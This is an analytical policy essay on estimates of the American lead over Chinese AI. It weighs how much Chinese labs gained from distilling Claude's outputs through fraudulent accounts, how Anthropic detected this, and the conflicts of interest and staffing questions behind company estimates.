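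The heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI estimated the capability gap between American and Chinese AI on a Stanford podcast in summer 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 (Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*). Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months, but thought it would probably be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies were not using distillation (training their models on the outputs of American ones). Sasha Baker of OpenAI gave a "best guess" of about six months. Baker agreed that distillation helped Chinese companies but thought they would have very capable models without it, and did not estimate how much difference it made.

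Neither explained how they reached their numbers, but their figures for the present lead are easy to check and agree with other estimates. Epoch AI, which publishes its data, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and the government testers' estimates are similar.

All of these gaps are backward-looking, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. They measure how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese one does now. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long China will need to reach today's American level. Chhabra's 18 months is a third kind of gap, for a world in which Chinese companies had never copied from American models. Nobody can observe that world, so the figure needs much more support than the other two.

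### What a company can see on its own platform

AI companies have records of how their own models are used, which no university or think tank can collect. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

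Anthropic looked for large numbers of accounts sending near-identical requests aimed at the same narrow skill. It linked the accounts to a laboratory through IP addresses, payment methods and other technical records. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers. Records from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

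China analysts can help assess a developer's intentions as well as its capabilities. DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own model to avoid those subjects. An engineer could see that the requests were repetitive, while an analyst who knew the Communist Party's rules on speech could judge which requests the law required and which went further.

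The records are less useful for judging results, because Anthropic can count what a laboratory took but cannot see how the laboratory used it, or how much worse its model would have been without it. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a laboratory gained. MiniMax had about 80% of the total, yet its founder was later unimpressed with the company's new model. Z.ai, which had overtaken DeepSeek in the American government's tests by July, does not appear in the February disclosure. It may have copied from another company, copied from Anthropic without being noticed, or not copied at all.

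Sasha Baker pointed out that each company also sees only its own customers. Resellers make even those customers hard to identify, because they mix the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary users. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

People outside AI companies who read Chinese can check some claims about distillation. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. They showed that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry, and that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but much of it concerns small models for particular uses, so it cannot show how much distillation has helped China's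 best models.

### What the 18-month claim assumes

If the American lead is six to nine months now and would have been 18 without distillation, distillation must be worth nine to 12 months to China. The most careful outside estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is only about 6.5 months. It appears in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026. IFP calculated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months before distillation. It based its estimate of distillation's effect partly on DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling R1.

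| Estimate | Present lead in months | Lead without distillation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra, Anthropic | 6 to 9 | About 18 | Not stated |
| Sasha Baker, OpenAI | About 6 | No figure | "Best guess" |
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | About 6.5 | About 13 | Computing power and published experiments |
| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 | 13 to 14, without any kind of following | Review of other estimates |

A rough calculation shows how far apart 13 and 18 months are. Suppose that every doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds the same number of months, d, to the lead. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, then:

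lead = d × log₂(R)

A computing power ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, computing power alone would produce an 18-month lead only if the ratio were about 46. Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 cites a study that puts the ratio at about 11 even if Washington tightens its controls, which would give a lead of only 11 months. The two studies count computing power differently, so the comparison is rough.

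Chhabra could answer that American companies have other advantages, such as better data and more experience, or that their best models are still unreleased. ChinaTalk adds about two months for unreleased models. It also argues that Chinese laboratories gain from following even without distillation, because they can wait a few months and buy training materials for a fraction of the price, or pick up research ideas that American companies have already tested. These points make a figure above 13 months more plausible, but they also mean that stopping distillation would not remove all the benefits of following.

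The claim also assumes that Chinese laboratories could not have found a substitute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from the best models are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress or that losing access to them would slow it much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Claude was unusually useful to distil from in early 2026 because no other model was quite as good at agentic work, and that this advantage would fade within months. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, still single out distillation because its effect may be large and American companies can do something about it.

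### How to test it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these defences have cut the data reaching distillers by 90% to 99%. This is close to an experiment on how much distillation matters. Lasting defences should widen the gap a great deal if distillation is worth as much as Chhabra thinks, but hardly at all if Beren is right.

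The answer will take time. Let s be the speed of Chinese progress as a fraction of American progress. The gap then grows by (1 − s) months every month, and a gap of seven months reaches 18 after:

11 / (1 − s) months

Even if Chinese progress stopped, this would take 11 months, and if China progressed at half the American speed, it would take 22. Nobody will be able to confirm the claim before late 2027, although a gap that was still seven months by then would be strong evidence against it.

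The first signs are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap might grow to nine months. But the American government had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed its releases for lack of them. Either the chip restrictions or the defences against copying could explain a wider gap. The defences may also be weakest in coding, where Chinese laboratories seem to have copied most, because a company can hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the tools it uses on a customer's computer. In September Anthropic disclosed a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, aimed largely at software engineering.

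Anthropic could run a cleaner test by training two small models with the same computing power, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and publishing the difference in their performance. It could also let outside researchers compare the dates of each campaign with the later scores of the laboratory that ran it. If MiniMax's models improved much more in coding, which the company targeted, than in subjects it didn't target, that would be better evidence than any count of exchanges.

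### The conflict of interest

Anthropic uses its assessments of China to argue for policies that would benefit it. Its May policy paper, *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), called on the government to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. The first would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, the second would protect its product, and the third would help it find customers. The Decoder (2026) noted that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Chhabra had made the company's case in testimony to senators the previous December (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, needed enough regulation to protect its edge over China but not so much that it hampered the business.

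Anthropic's figures have also shifted in a direction that suits the company. In May, it put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". It thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible by 2028 if the government closed the loopholes on both chips and distillation. A few weeks later, Chhabra said the absence of distillation alone would have been worth about 18 months. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since the first is about the future and the second about what might have been, but Chhabra claimed a similar gain from only one of the two measures.

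Chhabra also has a personal stake. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* records that he led the development of American export control policy at the White House between 2021 and 2025. He knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but he was judging his own policy when he said on the podcast that China might well be ahead without the controls.

An AI company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its lead, so a reader cannot simply assume that it exaggerates. Customers and investors like to hear that the lead is long, while lawmakers are more likely to act if they think it is in danger. People can also use the same estimate to support opposite policies. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, used "six to nine months" to argue that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports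 hearing people in Washington argue that measures against distillation would lengthen the lead and so make it safer to slow down.

The companies' best reply is that they have evidence nobody else has. Without Anthropic's records, the public would not know that MiniMax had been copying from Claude before releasing its own model, and a government that ignored such reports because of who wrote them would be worse informed. The companies also do not always argue for their own advantage. Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and Sasha Baker volunteered that not all distillation is bad. These are good reasons to believe what the companies report seeing on their own systems. They give much less support to the companies' claims about what Chinese laboratories could have done without them, because the companies have no special evidence about that.

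### Published methods, outside review and independent institutes

The easiest safeguard is for a company to publish its reasoning. Anthropic explained in general terms how it identified the three laboratories, but had to withhold some detail because distillers could use a full account to avoid detection. It could, however, publish the calculation behind its 18-month figure, including the assumptions, without helping anyone copy Claude. It could also publish forecasts of the gap for fixed dates, which anyone could check against the results.

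The account records are too sensitive to publish, but a few outside reviewers with confidential access could check whether Anthropic had blamed the right laboratories and counted correctly. Anthropic says that other companies that saw the same activity confirmed some of its findings, but those companies want the same policies as Anthropic. The American government's testing unit would be a more natural reviewer if it were publishing its work again.

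Independent institutes can challenge a company's conclusions, as IFP did with its lower estimate, but they depend on the companies for evidence about distillation. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank, wrote about the problem in June and cited Anthropic and OpenAI as having documented distillation by named Chinese companies. Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, sits on the trust that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. He also sits on the national security advisory council that Anthropic announced in August 2025, alongside a former deputy director of the CIA. A year later the former president of the Carnegie Endowment, another leading institute, moved to Anthropic. None of this shows that either institute changed its findings, and CNAS's estimate of the gap does not obviously favour anyone. But readers who treat CNAS as a check on Anthropic should know about the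 connection.

Companies could also change whom their analysts report to. Anthropic's geopolitics analyst was to join the policy team, help form its positions, and work with the communications and commercial staff. The CIA's cybernetics branch combined similar duties under John Ford. An analyst who reported to someone outside the policy team would find it easier to write that the Chinese were doing well without Claude.

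### Whether companies draw specialists from government

A salary of $265,000 is well above what the American government pays its analysts, so some have probably left for that kind of money, but the public cases do not show that pay was the reason. James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 2015, joined Anthropic in May 2026 to lead work on how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China (Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026)). The Pentagon had closed his office more than a year earlier, and the smaller version it opened in October 2025 did not keep him. Baker said he joined Anthropic to work on whether present institutions can survive AI.

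Others have left government for research institutes. Jonathan Czin, who had served at a CIA station overseas and then as the White House's director for China, went to Brookings. Chris McGuire, who had worked on chip controls at the White House, went to the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials can still read what they publish, but most of what a company analyst writes stays inside the company. Officials' access to company analysts can also depend on politics. James Baker joined Anthropic partway through the company's six-month withdrawal from federal work, which President Trump had ordered.

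Chhabra said on the podcast that the government does not have to match private salaries, because many AI developers would take a pay cut for work that mattered. He was talking about engineers, and he had himself left government for a company. China specialists may feel the same way, but an agency is not offering them that kind of work if it lays them off or moves them to another subject after three years.

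AI companies probably hire few China analysts, but they want the people whom agencies find hardest to replace. In the earlier example of an office of 100 with 43 veterans, if three companies each hired two veterans, the office would lose 6% of its staff but 14% of its veterans. A company that hired from hedge funds instead would not take staff from the government. To find out whether they are losing people to AI companies, agencies could ask departing China specialists where they are going and what would have kept them.
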